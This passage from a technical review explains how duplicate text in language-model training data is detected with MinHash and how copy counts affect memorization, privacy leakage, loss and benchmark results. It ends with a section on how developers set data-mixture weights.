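A and B are the sets of word sequences in the two documents, with each sequence typically five words long. Suppose the running club's race report has 100 words and no repeated phrases, so it contains 96 five-word sequences. If the regional federation changes one word in the middle, five sequences change. The two versions share 91 of 101 sequences, and s is 0.90. If the federation changes ten evenly spaced words, the versions share only 46 of 146 sequences, and s falls to 0.32, although 90% of the words are still the same.

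Calculating s for every pair would again take too long, so most pipelines estimate it with a method called MinHash:

1. The program hashes every five-word sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Each sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the documents get the same minimum only if they share that sequence. This happens with probability s.
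2. It repeats this with many different hash functions, which gives each document a list of minimums.
3. It divides the list into *b* bands of *r* values each. Two documents count as a match if all *r* values agree in at least one band.

All the values in one band agree with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. The program misses the pair only if all *b* bands fail. The probability of catching it is therefore

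1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 values, aiming at documents that are at least 75% similar. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 values, which takes 80 times as many hashes. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Similarity of the pair | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
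| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |

A MinHash pipeline therefore applies its similarity threshold probabilistically. With FineWeb's setting, about 23 of every 100 pairs that are 75% similar go undetected, while 5 of every 100 pairs that are only 50% similar count as duplicates. More hashes make the cut-off sharper but require more computation. Lee and colleagues also ran a slower comparison on each match, which removes false matches but can't recover pairs that MinHash missed.

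Deduplication programs catch large groups of copies more easily than single pairs. They usually link matching pairs into groups and keep one document from each, so a document needs to match only one other member of its group. Some copies will still remain in any large corpus, especially copies with many small changes.

### How recitation rises with the number of copies

Lee and colleagues found many duplicates even in corpora whose developers had already tried to remove them. In C4, 3.0% of documents had a near copy, and repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7.2% of all tokens. In RealNews, the figures were 13.6% and 19.4%. One garbled 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4.

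They then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on C4 as published, one on C4 without near copies and one on C4 without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as recited if it was part of a 50-token sequence that appeared word for word in the training data. The table shows the share of recited tokens after one and two epochs (full passes over the corpus).

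| Training data | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| C4 without near copies | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| C4 without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced recitation by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch, but only by a factor of 6 to 9 after two. Recitation rose in the two deduplicated models, possibly because a second epoch repeats every text that remains, though each figure comes from a single model. The deduplicated models still continued duplicated passages correctly more often than unique ones, which suggests that some copies had survived deduplication.

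Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how recitation rises with the number of copies in the training data. On average, models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. A proportional increase would have been tenfold. Because the rise is so steep, even imperfect deduplication can help a lot. If recitation followed a power law between one copy and ten, cutting ten copies to two would reduce it by a factor of 125. In their experiments, a model trained on deduplicated text produced about one-twentieth as much training text as one trained without deduplication. The methods then available for detecting memorized text did hardly better than chance on sequences with a single copy.

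Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, asked a different question: whether a model completes a text when given its beginning. They took about 500,000 sequences from the Pile, deliberately including many with large numbers of copies, and prompted GPT-Neo models with all but the last 50 tokens. A sequence counted as memorized if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly. They found three regularities, all roughly log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of the cause by a fixed factor adds about the same number of percentage points:

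- **Copies.** Models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies, and completed more of them as the number of copies multiplied.
- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 points.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

Some sequences are so predictable that any good model could complete them. To control for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorization. The percentages are high because the sample favoured duplicated text. Using a random sample, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

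Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained with repeated passages removed had memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original. Above roughly 100 copies, deduplication no longer helped. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication methods missed some versions of the most repeated texts. This is plausible because a method that misses 5% of copies would leave about one copy of a text that appears 20 times, but about 100 copies of a text that appears 2,000 times.

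### What random insertion adds

All these studies relied on copies that were already in the corpus. Texts with many copies differ from texts with few in other ways, which can distort the results. For example, the T5 models that Carlini and colleagues tested memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. The first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. A software licence is both common and formulaic, so repetition may not be the only reason models recite it.

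Comparing different models also makes it hard to isolate the effect of deduplication. Carlini and colleagues found that a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlapped with the Pile, had memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which had 125 million parameters. They could not tell whether this was due to deduplication or to other differences between the two corpora.

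Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided the problem by choosing at random how many copies of each text to insert into the training data. Any differences in subject, style or difficulty between texts with 64 copies and texts with none are then due to chance. If a model consistently predicts the repeated texts better, the copies must be the cause.

The team trained eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. For each combination of model size and corpus size, they trained a standard model on the plain corpus and another on the corpus with inserted texts. These texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chats and benchmark questions. Each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although the smaller collections used only some of these numbers. To keep the counts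 accurate, the team first deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

One test was whether someone could tell from a model's loss that it had trained on a passage. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen inserted passage above one the researchers held back. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The table shows results for passages from little-read books, in models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column is a control, since the standard model trained on none of the passages.

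| Copies inserted | 1B model | 8B model | Standard 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach the same score. A single copy had almost no detectable effect on either model, since the control scored about as high. At 64 copies, or only one per 8 billion tokens of training text, the larger model revealed the passages nearly every time.

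It takes fewer copies of a passage to detect memorization than to make a model recite the passage. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but the model began to reproduce the passage word for word only at 16 copies. Recall also depends on how much of the text the prompt contains. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail almost every time when prompted with most of the text, but it did much worse when given only the name. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all such measurements as lower bounds on memorization.

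### Dilution and forgetting

The number of copies isn't enough to predict memorization. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. Sixteen copies amount to one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

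This advice depends on the number of copies staying fixed, as it did in the experiment. Doubling a web corpus may also double the copies of a widely reposted text, which would leave the text's relative frequency unchanged, so dilution and deduplication work best together.

The timing of the copies matters too. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model with the same copies spread throughout training. In versions saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked when they ended and then declined.

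Forgetting probably also helps explain dilution, because copies in a larger corpus are further apart and the model has more time to forget each one before it sees the next. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text early in training, but they tested this only on the smaller model size, and larger models memorize more from the same number of copies. The developer would also need to know which text is sensitive, and leaving that text out would usually be safer.

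### Copies with a few words changed

In *Hubble*, almost identical test questions got past the team's check for duplicates. The standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, a test of whether a model understands sentences with omitted words. The models trained on data with insertions answered more than half of its questions correctly, including questions that the researchers had never inserted. Many ELLie questions share their first sentence, and random assignment had put near copies into groups that were inserted different numbers of times.

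Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much such near copies contribute to memorization. They were studying copyright traps, artificial sequences that authors can hide in their work to detect whether a developer later trained on it. A trap needs many copies to be detectable, but deduplication may remove identical ones. The researchers generated 100 traps of 100 tokens and inserted each of them ten times into a public-domain book. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and tested whether they could detect the traps, again using AUC:

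- With ten identical copies, the score was 0.90.
- With one original and nine versions that each had four tokens replaced, it was 0.87.
- With 32 tokens replaced in each version, it was 0.68.
- With a single copy, it was 0.59.

Nine versions with four changes each therefore had nearly the same effect as nine exact copies. Four evenly spaced changes were also enough to avoid the usual rule that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens. MinHash would probably miss the traps too, because it compares whole documents and the traps made up only a tiny part of each book.

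The researchers trained on only 8.7 million tokens, so ten copies of a text amounted to one every 870,000 tokens, thousands of times the highest rate in *Hubble*'s larger corpus. This makes it hard to estimate from the scores how many near copies a model would have to train on in pretraining before it memorized a text. The comparison between exact and altered copies is more informative, and it matters in practice because near copies are common. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one version with at most four tokens changed.

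These near copies also make the earlier studies harder to interpret, because a sequence with five exact copies may have many more altered ones. Researchers who count only the exact copies will then overestimate how easily a model memorizes a sequence from five copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a result by Liu and colleagues that models can sometimes complete a text word for word when that exact text never appeared in training. Near copies may help explain this result.

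A model can memorize personal details from copies that share little wording, and removing exact duplicates would not prevent this. In another *Hubble* experiment, Wei and colleagues had a language model reword each biography every time it was inserted. When they supplied all the other details of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model picked out the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When they supplied only the person's name, the model trained on reworded versions did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for the most repeated biographies. Varied wording seems to have led the model to associate the facts with the name rather than with a fixed passage.

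### Other people's data

Whether a model reveals one person's details can depend on which other people's details are in the training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each address once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on this text, prompted it with 25,000 snippets of web text and counted how many of the addresses it produced.

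They first varied how many addresses the training data contained. A model trained for three epochs on half of the addresses revealed 57, and a model trained on all of them revealed 283. The full set had more addresses to reveal, but adding addresses also usually exposed more of the original ones. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller set and a larger one that included it, the model trained on the larger set revealed more of the shared addresses. In the most extreme case, it revealed over seven times as many.

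Removing addresses could expose others too. The team deleted every address that the model had revealed, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not. The team needed four rounds before no new addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain this.

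The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses an unusually high probability. When the prompts are fixed and the model always picks the most likely next token, deleting the most likely address may simply allow the next most likely one to appear. In that case, the first model had already partly memorized these addresses, but the first round of testing did not show it.

Borkar and colleagues also found 177 cases in which an address became extractable well after the model had trained on it, usually when later text contained similar names. When they removed the later text with overlapping names and repeated that part of training, only 10 of the addresses still became extractable. Some addresses that the model seemed to have forgotten also came back later. This weakens the case for relying on early placement, because a test at the end of pretraining may miss text that further training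 can bring back.

Fine-tuning on a small body of text packed with email addresses exaggerates these effects compared with ordinary pretraining. But the experiment isolates an effect that deduplication can't address, because two colleagues' addresses aren't copies of each other. A shared first name or company domain can be enough for one address to affect the other.

### Whole books

The longest recitations found so far are of books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model the next 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the following 50 exactly. This probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny for almost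 any text the model has not memorized. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

The table shows how much of two novels the researchers could recover, counting only passages with a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
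| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |

Llama 3.1 70B could regenerate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words of the book's opening chapter. Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2% recoverable even at a lower threshold. The model had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, an average that hides this difference between books. The test is unlikely to count good guesses as memorization, because in a novel published after the model's training ended, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near the threshold.

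The number of copies in the training data is the most likely explanation for the difference between the two novels. *Memorization* (2025) reports that a Llama model reproduced more of a book the more reader ratings it had, which the paper uses as a rough guide to how often a book appears in the training data. In *Hubble*, popular and little-read books had the same numbers of inserted copies, and popularity made no noticeable difference to memorization in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger. Popular books therefore seem to be memorized mainly because more of their text is in the training data, although *Hubble*'s models are much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B.

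The two Llama models are similar in size, so size can't explain the difference. Llama 3.1 also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than Llama 1, which should have diluted *Harry Potter* if the number of copies had stayed the same. Meta probably included more copies or longer quotations in the Llama 3.1 corpus, or trained on its book collections more than once. Outsiders can't check, because Meta has not released the corpus.

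Deduplicating web pages may do little to reduce memorization of books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that 90% of the longest passages reproduced by commercial models were missing from two large web corpora, while 80 of the 81 books tested were in pirated collections. This suggests that the models were trained on complete copies of the books.

Developers can also leave the copies in place and change the training procedure. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, describes Goldfish loss, which leaves out selected tokens when calculating the loss so the model does not learn to predict a passage as one unbroken sequence. To test Goldfish loss, the developers inserted book passages into the corpus at various frequencies. In both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, word-for-word recall stayed at the baseline level regardless of how often a passage had appeared. The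 test covered only exact wording, and the rewritten biographies in *Hubble* show that a model can retain personal details without retaining the exact wording.

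## What else does repeated text do to a model?

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting text it has never trained on. A few copies of everything do little harm, but hundreds of copies of a small part of the corpus can waste a large share of the training computation. Removing every duplicate isn't clearly the best policy, because widely copied pages seem to be better training text than pages nobody copied.

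### A small part many times, or everything a few times

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were copies of one small set of documents. They varied the size of this set and the number of copies. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times. It then predicted new text roughly as well as an ordinary model half its size.

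Rough numbers from the paper suggest why. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2, while the loss on fully memorized text is 0. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its training data and, as a result, becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training minimises the average loss, so it favours memorization even though the model gets worse at new text.

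This also suggests why the damage peaks at an intermediate number of copies. The model can't memorize a large set repeated only a few times, and memorizing a tiny set repeated thousands of times takes little capacity.

Repeated training text especially harmed the models' ability to copy from earlier in the same passage. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, and the text was repeated the most damaging number of times, some models did no better on this test than models a third their size trained without repeats. On general text, the same repeats hurt performance at most as much as making the model 15% smaller. Near the end of the *Harry Potter* paragraph, a very small model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained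 with repeats gave it less than 4%. The researchers also found damage to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole corpus instead. They trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. From about 400 training runs, they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

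D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition makes the corpus worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text.

These results are consistent. In the four-epoch run, the model trained on each passage only four times, and 44 billion tokens were probably far more than it could memorize. In Hernandez and colleagues' worst case, the model trained about 100 times on a set of 100 million tokens. They also found that a few copies did little damage. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that too much repetition was harmful, as loss began to rise partway through training in models trained for 44 epochs. Their formula can't represent this rise because it allows extra epochs to become useless but not harmful.

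*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a separate penalty for this harm. In its account, repeated tokens still help the model, but the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. It rises more steeply when the model is larger or there is less unique text, so four epochs may not be safe for every model.

Developers can reduce the harm from repeated text by changing the training settings. Fang and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step and tends to limit memorization. They trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Training for ten epochs on a tenth of the text, instead of one epoch on all of it, lowered the average benchmark score from 55.0 to 48.9. Doubling the weight decay brought it back up to 52.3.

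### The most damaging number of copies

Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, so their small models saw many more tokens per parameter than their large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) scaled the number of tokens with model size, using 20 tokens per parameter as the standard. They trained six sizes of model, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web text. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens, but the number of copies of each ranged up to 20,000.

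Loss was again highest at an intermediate number of copies. The table shows the worst case for the smallest and largest models. "Compute lost" compares each run with one that reached the same loss without repeats.

| Model size | Copies of each document | Unique tokens in the repeated set | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 | 19% |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million | 33% |

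The largest model lost the equivalent of a third of its compute. It would have lost only roughly 10% if the repeated tokens had simply taught it nothing, so the repeats must have interfered with what it learned from the rest. The loss at its worst was only 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repeats, which makes the damage easy to overlook. But loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a lot of wasted compute. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, cutting the largest model's compute by a third raises its loss by only about 0.08.

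The most damaging amount of repeated data grows slightly more slowly than compute, although the paper's abstract states that it grows faster. The fitted exponent is 0.93, so ten times the compute raises the amount by a factor of about 8.5. The amount grows faster than the training set, from about 0.007% of the tokens for the smallest model to 0.065% for the largest. This fits the explanation that larger models can memorize larger sets.

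The most damaging number of copies falls as models grow. Extending the trend gives about seven copies for a model with 8 billion parameters. Above roughly 60 billion, it gives less than one copy, which is impossible, so the trend must change somewhere. The researchers don't treat it as an exact prediction for very large models, and they ran each configuration only once, on a single corpus. But if the most damaging number shifts with model size at all, developers who test deduplication settings on small models may overlook the copies that would most harm a large one.

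Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression, a much simpler statistical method. Their regression included only some of the variables that determined the right answer. In any single example, the missing variables may happen to line up with the visible ones. These coincidences tend to cancel out across many different examples, but copies repeat the same coincidence, and the regression fits it as if it were a real pattern. This suggests the problem is not specific to the design of language models.

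### Texts with the same meaning

Two texts can repeat the same information in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn from such texts as if they were copies. It compared the documents' gradients, which are the directions in which training on each document would change the model's parameters. If two documents have nearly the same gradient, training on the second teaches the model little that is new.

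The researchers translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German, and also made versions with small surface changes, such as missing words or alternating capital letters. In weaker models, a page's gradient was often no closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated English page. In stronger models, the gradients of both the translated and the altered pages were consistently closer to the original's. The paper's theory also covers paraphrases, but the experiment didn't include them.

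To estimate how much such overlap reduces the value of a corpus, Kazdan and colleagues defined an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

n is the number of documents the model trains on, and K is the number of distinct meanings among them, assumed to be equally common. ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning rather than wording. On average, each document has (n − 1)/K others with the same meaning, and its gradient overlaps with each of theirs by ρ. The denominator adds up this overlap.

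Suppose a model trains on 10 million documents with 1 million distinct meanings, so that each document has about ten others like it. If ρ is 0.05, the denominator is 1.5 and the documents are equivalent to about 6.7 million independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 6 and they are equivalent to only about 1.7 million. Adding documents with the same meanings cannot raise the total above K/ρ, which is 2 million in the second case. A stronger model has a higher ρ, so the same corpus contains less independent information for it.

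This probably overstates the waste, because a model can learn different things from different versions of a text. A translation helps it learn the second language, and in *Hubble*, training on reworded biographies made a model better at recalling details about a person from their name alone.

To measure how often web pages resemble one another, the researchers ran an embedding model on 192 million already deduplicated pages. They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and found each page's nearest neighbour. Neighbours became closer at a steady rate as the samples grew, but much faster once the samples exceeded about 10 million pages. In a corpus of synthetic text, the acceleration began at about a tenth of that size. The researchers interpret this as a rapid increase in pages with the same meaning. Some of the increase may come from near copies that deduplication missed, since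 a larger sample is more likely to include both copies.

The evidence that texts with the same meaning harm training is indirect. The researchers didn't have the resources to train models large enough to treat translations as copies, so they used exact copies as a stand-in. They drew training documents at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but increasingly harmed larger ones. The largest model also trained on about ten times as many tokens as the smallest, so it saw each page from the same pool about ten times as often. The experiment confirms that a limited supply of distinct text becomes a bigger problem as training grows, but it didn't test whether translations or paraphrases do the same damage as exact copies.

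### When deduplication removes too much

Penedo and colleagues found while building FineWeb that removing more duplicates can produce a worse model. They first deduplicated all the Common Crawl snapshots against one another, from the newest to the oldest, which reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A model trained on the result did little better than one trained without any deduplication. When they instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on that data scored higher, matching one trained on RefinedWeb.

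The order of deduplication helps explain this, and also why the text removed from the 2013 snapshot was better than the text that remained. A page from 2013 survived only if no later snapshot contained a copy. Good pages often stay online or get reposted, so deduplication removed most of them. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from groups smaller than about 100 can do harm.

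Results from other languages also vary. *FineWeb2* deduplicated the text in each language across all snapshots, then trained models on 350 billion tokens from before and after. Deduplication generally helped, but the gains varied widely and had no clear relationship to how much text a language had. *FineWeb2* then gave documents extra weight based on how many copies they originally had, which improved results even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all.

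Fang and colleagues separated two effects of duplicate documents. The number of copies indicates how popular a document is, and training on those copies exposes the model to the same text repeatedly. The DCLM-Baseline dataset still contains many duplicates because its developers deduplicated it in separate parts. The researchers selected 138 billion of the dataset's 3.8 trillion tokens in four ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

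| Selection method | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop all copies of a document together | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Reduce every document to one copy, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from the corpus as it is | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

A random sample this small rarely includes two copies of the same document, but documents with many copies are more likely to be in it. The third method therefore favours popular documents without repeating them much, and it did better than the second, which gives every document an equal chance. The fourth also favours popular documents and did about as well as the third, even though it discards more than 96% of the corpus. The first method, which preserves the repetition, did worst. In this corpus, it was better to favour documents with many copies without training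 on every copy.

The gap on MMLU is probably less important than it looks. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on fully deduplicated text scored only slightly above the 25% expected by chance, so the 14-point gap may partly reflect that the other model had just learned to handle the test's format. With 12-billion-parameter models and a different deduplication program, the gap was only 1.5 points (58.3 against 56.8).

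Copy counts also worked better when combined with a quality classifier. Fang and colleagues ranked each document by its copy count and by its classifier score, then used the worse of the two ranks. Training on one copy of each top-ranked document gave the best results in that comparison, with 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU.

### How many copies to keep

Developers can also keep more than one copy of a repeated text without keeping them all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, chose the number of copies separately for each repeated passage, typically a line or a few sentences. In the samples they read, the most frequent passages were mostly menus, copyright notices, advertisements and other templates. Passages with only a few copies were more often ordinary paragraphs, quotations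 or reposted text. Among passages with similar numbers of copies, longer ones were more often templates or wholesale copying.

Their rule therefore keeps a larger share of short, less frequent passages. For a passage with C copies and a length of L characters, it keeps

1 + (C × 0.97^(C − 1) − 1) × (1 − L/512)

copies, rounded up. Passages of 512 characters or more always keep one. For a passage of 128 characters, the rule keeps 4 of 5 copies, 10 of 33, but only 1 of 200. A further step restores very short deletions so that documents don't end up full of small gaps.

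Wang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from several versions of FineWeb-Edu. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge.

| Deduplication | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.9 | 78.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| Near-copies of whole documents removed | 27.7 | 77.9 | 57.7 | 51.5 |
| Same, then one copy of each passage | 24.3 | 77.4 | 60.2 | 52.1 |
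| Same, then a variable number of copies | 28.1 | 78.9 | 59.4 | 52.9 |

With the same method of finding duplicates, the variable rule did better on average than keeping one copy of each passage. But an older method, which removes exact repeats within separate parts of the corpus, averaged 52.8, so the evidence for this particular rule is weak. The older method also leaves some duplicates of less frequent passages, because it doesn't compare passages across parts of the corpus. Both results suggest that keeping some duplicates is better than keeping only one copy.

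### Do copies show what is worth knowing?

One explanation for these results is that people copy text they find useful, so the number of copies reflects how many people found it useful. If so, removing copies should particularly hurt a model's factual knowledge, because the facts people ask about are often repeated on many pages.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support this. Keeping one copy of each passage gave the lowest scores of any method on both factual tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. But it gave a higher MMLU score than adding no deduplication, and MMLU also requires considerable factual knowledge. Removing near-copies of whole documents raised the Natural Questions score but lowered the TriviaQA score. Several of these differences are about one point and could be noise.

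*Hubble* counted how often invented biographies appeared in the training text and then tested whether the model knew their details. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues ran this kind of test for particular facts. More copies made the details easier to recall, so repetition can teach a model facts. But the facts were random, so the experiment couldn't show whether widely copied facts are more accurate or more useful than others.

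Many copies also don't reflect anyone's judgement. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Common Crawl often revisits the same address when the page hasn't changed. A page with copies in 50 snapshots may have stayed online for years, which may be a sign of quality but isn't the same as 50 people choosing to repost it. For the most heavily repeated text, most copies come from templates.

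Even when people chose to copy a text, the number of copies reflects the preferences of those who publish most online. Fang and colleagues warn that repeating or resampling documents can add to bias, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that aggressive filtering of repetitive text could remove useful material in less common subjects and languages. A developer who gives extra weight to widely copied pages might further reduce the already tiny share of dialects such as African American Language in filtered corpora, though none of these experiments measured that effect.

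## How do mixture weights change what a model knows and does?

Developers also decide how often to repeat text when they set mixture weights. A source's weight, its share of the training tokens, determines how many epochs the model trains on it:

epochs = weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source

In a training run of one trillion tokens, a 4-billion-token encyclopedia with a mixture weight of 1% supplies 10 billion tokens, so the model trains on it 2.5 times. A 10-trillion-token web pool with a weight of 80% supplies 800 billion tokens, or 0.08 epochs, so the model never trains on most of it. Although the web pool has 80 times the weight, the average encyclopedia page appears about 31 times as often as the average web page.

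The same weight leads to more repetition in a longer run. At 1% of ten trillion tokens, the model would train on the encyclopedia 25 times, enough for the costs of repetition to matter. Developers can prevent this by capping each weight, as Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, did for Olmo 3:

weight ≤ *k* × tokens in the source / total training tokens

Here *k* is the largest number of epochs the developer will accept. With *k* = 4, the encyclopedia's weight can't exceed 1.6% in the shorter run or 0.16% in the longer one.

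### How developers choose the weights

Many developers set weights by hand. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens in four stages. The team changed the weights between stages as benchmark results came in, saved some of their best mathematics and code data for the end, and tried to keep most sources to four or five epochs. The run cost about $250,000 in computing, which made it too expensive to repeat in full with several different recipes.

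DoReMi, an automatic method from 2023, uses two small models. Developers train the first, called the reference model, with default weights. As they train the second, they raise the weight of any domain (a group of texts with a common source or subject) where the second model's loss is higher than the reference model's. They compare the two losses because some text is hard for any model to predict. If both models have a loss of 4.0 on poetry, more poetry may not help. If the second model has a loss of 1.5 on code and the reference model 1.4, code gets more weight, even though its loss is lower than poetry's. The final weights are averages over the second model's training run. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that the weights can swing widely during training because the loss measured on each domain is noisy.

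A third approach predicts the best weights from many small training runs:

1. The developer draws up many candidate mixes at random.
2. They train a small "proxy" model on each mix and measure its performance.
3. They fit a regression that predicts performance from the weights.
4. They search for the mix with the best predicted performance and use it for the full-sized model.

RegMix, the best-known version, trained 512 proxy models on mixes of 17 domains, with 1 million parameters and 1 billion tokens each, according to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026). The approach relies on small and large models ranking mixes in roughly the same order. Chen and colleagues tested this by training proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixes. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters, but about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more. (They also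 found that RegMix's "1 million" models were really closer to 15 million.)

They recommend at least three proxy runs for every domain, plus three more. For 24 domains, that is 75 runs. With their proxies of 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, this takes about 7% of the computation needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Their regression, adapted from an earlier method called data mixing laws, predicts the loss on each task as

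c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

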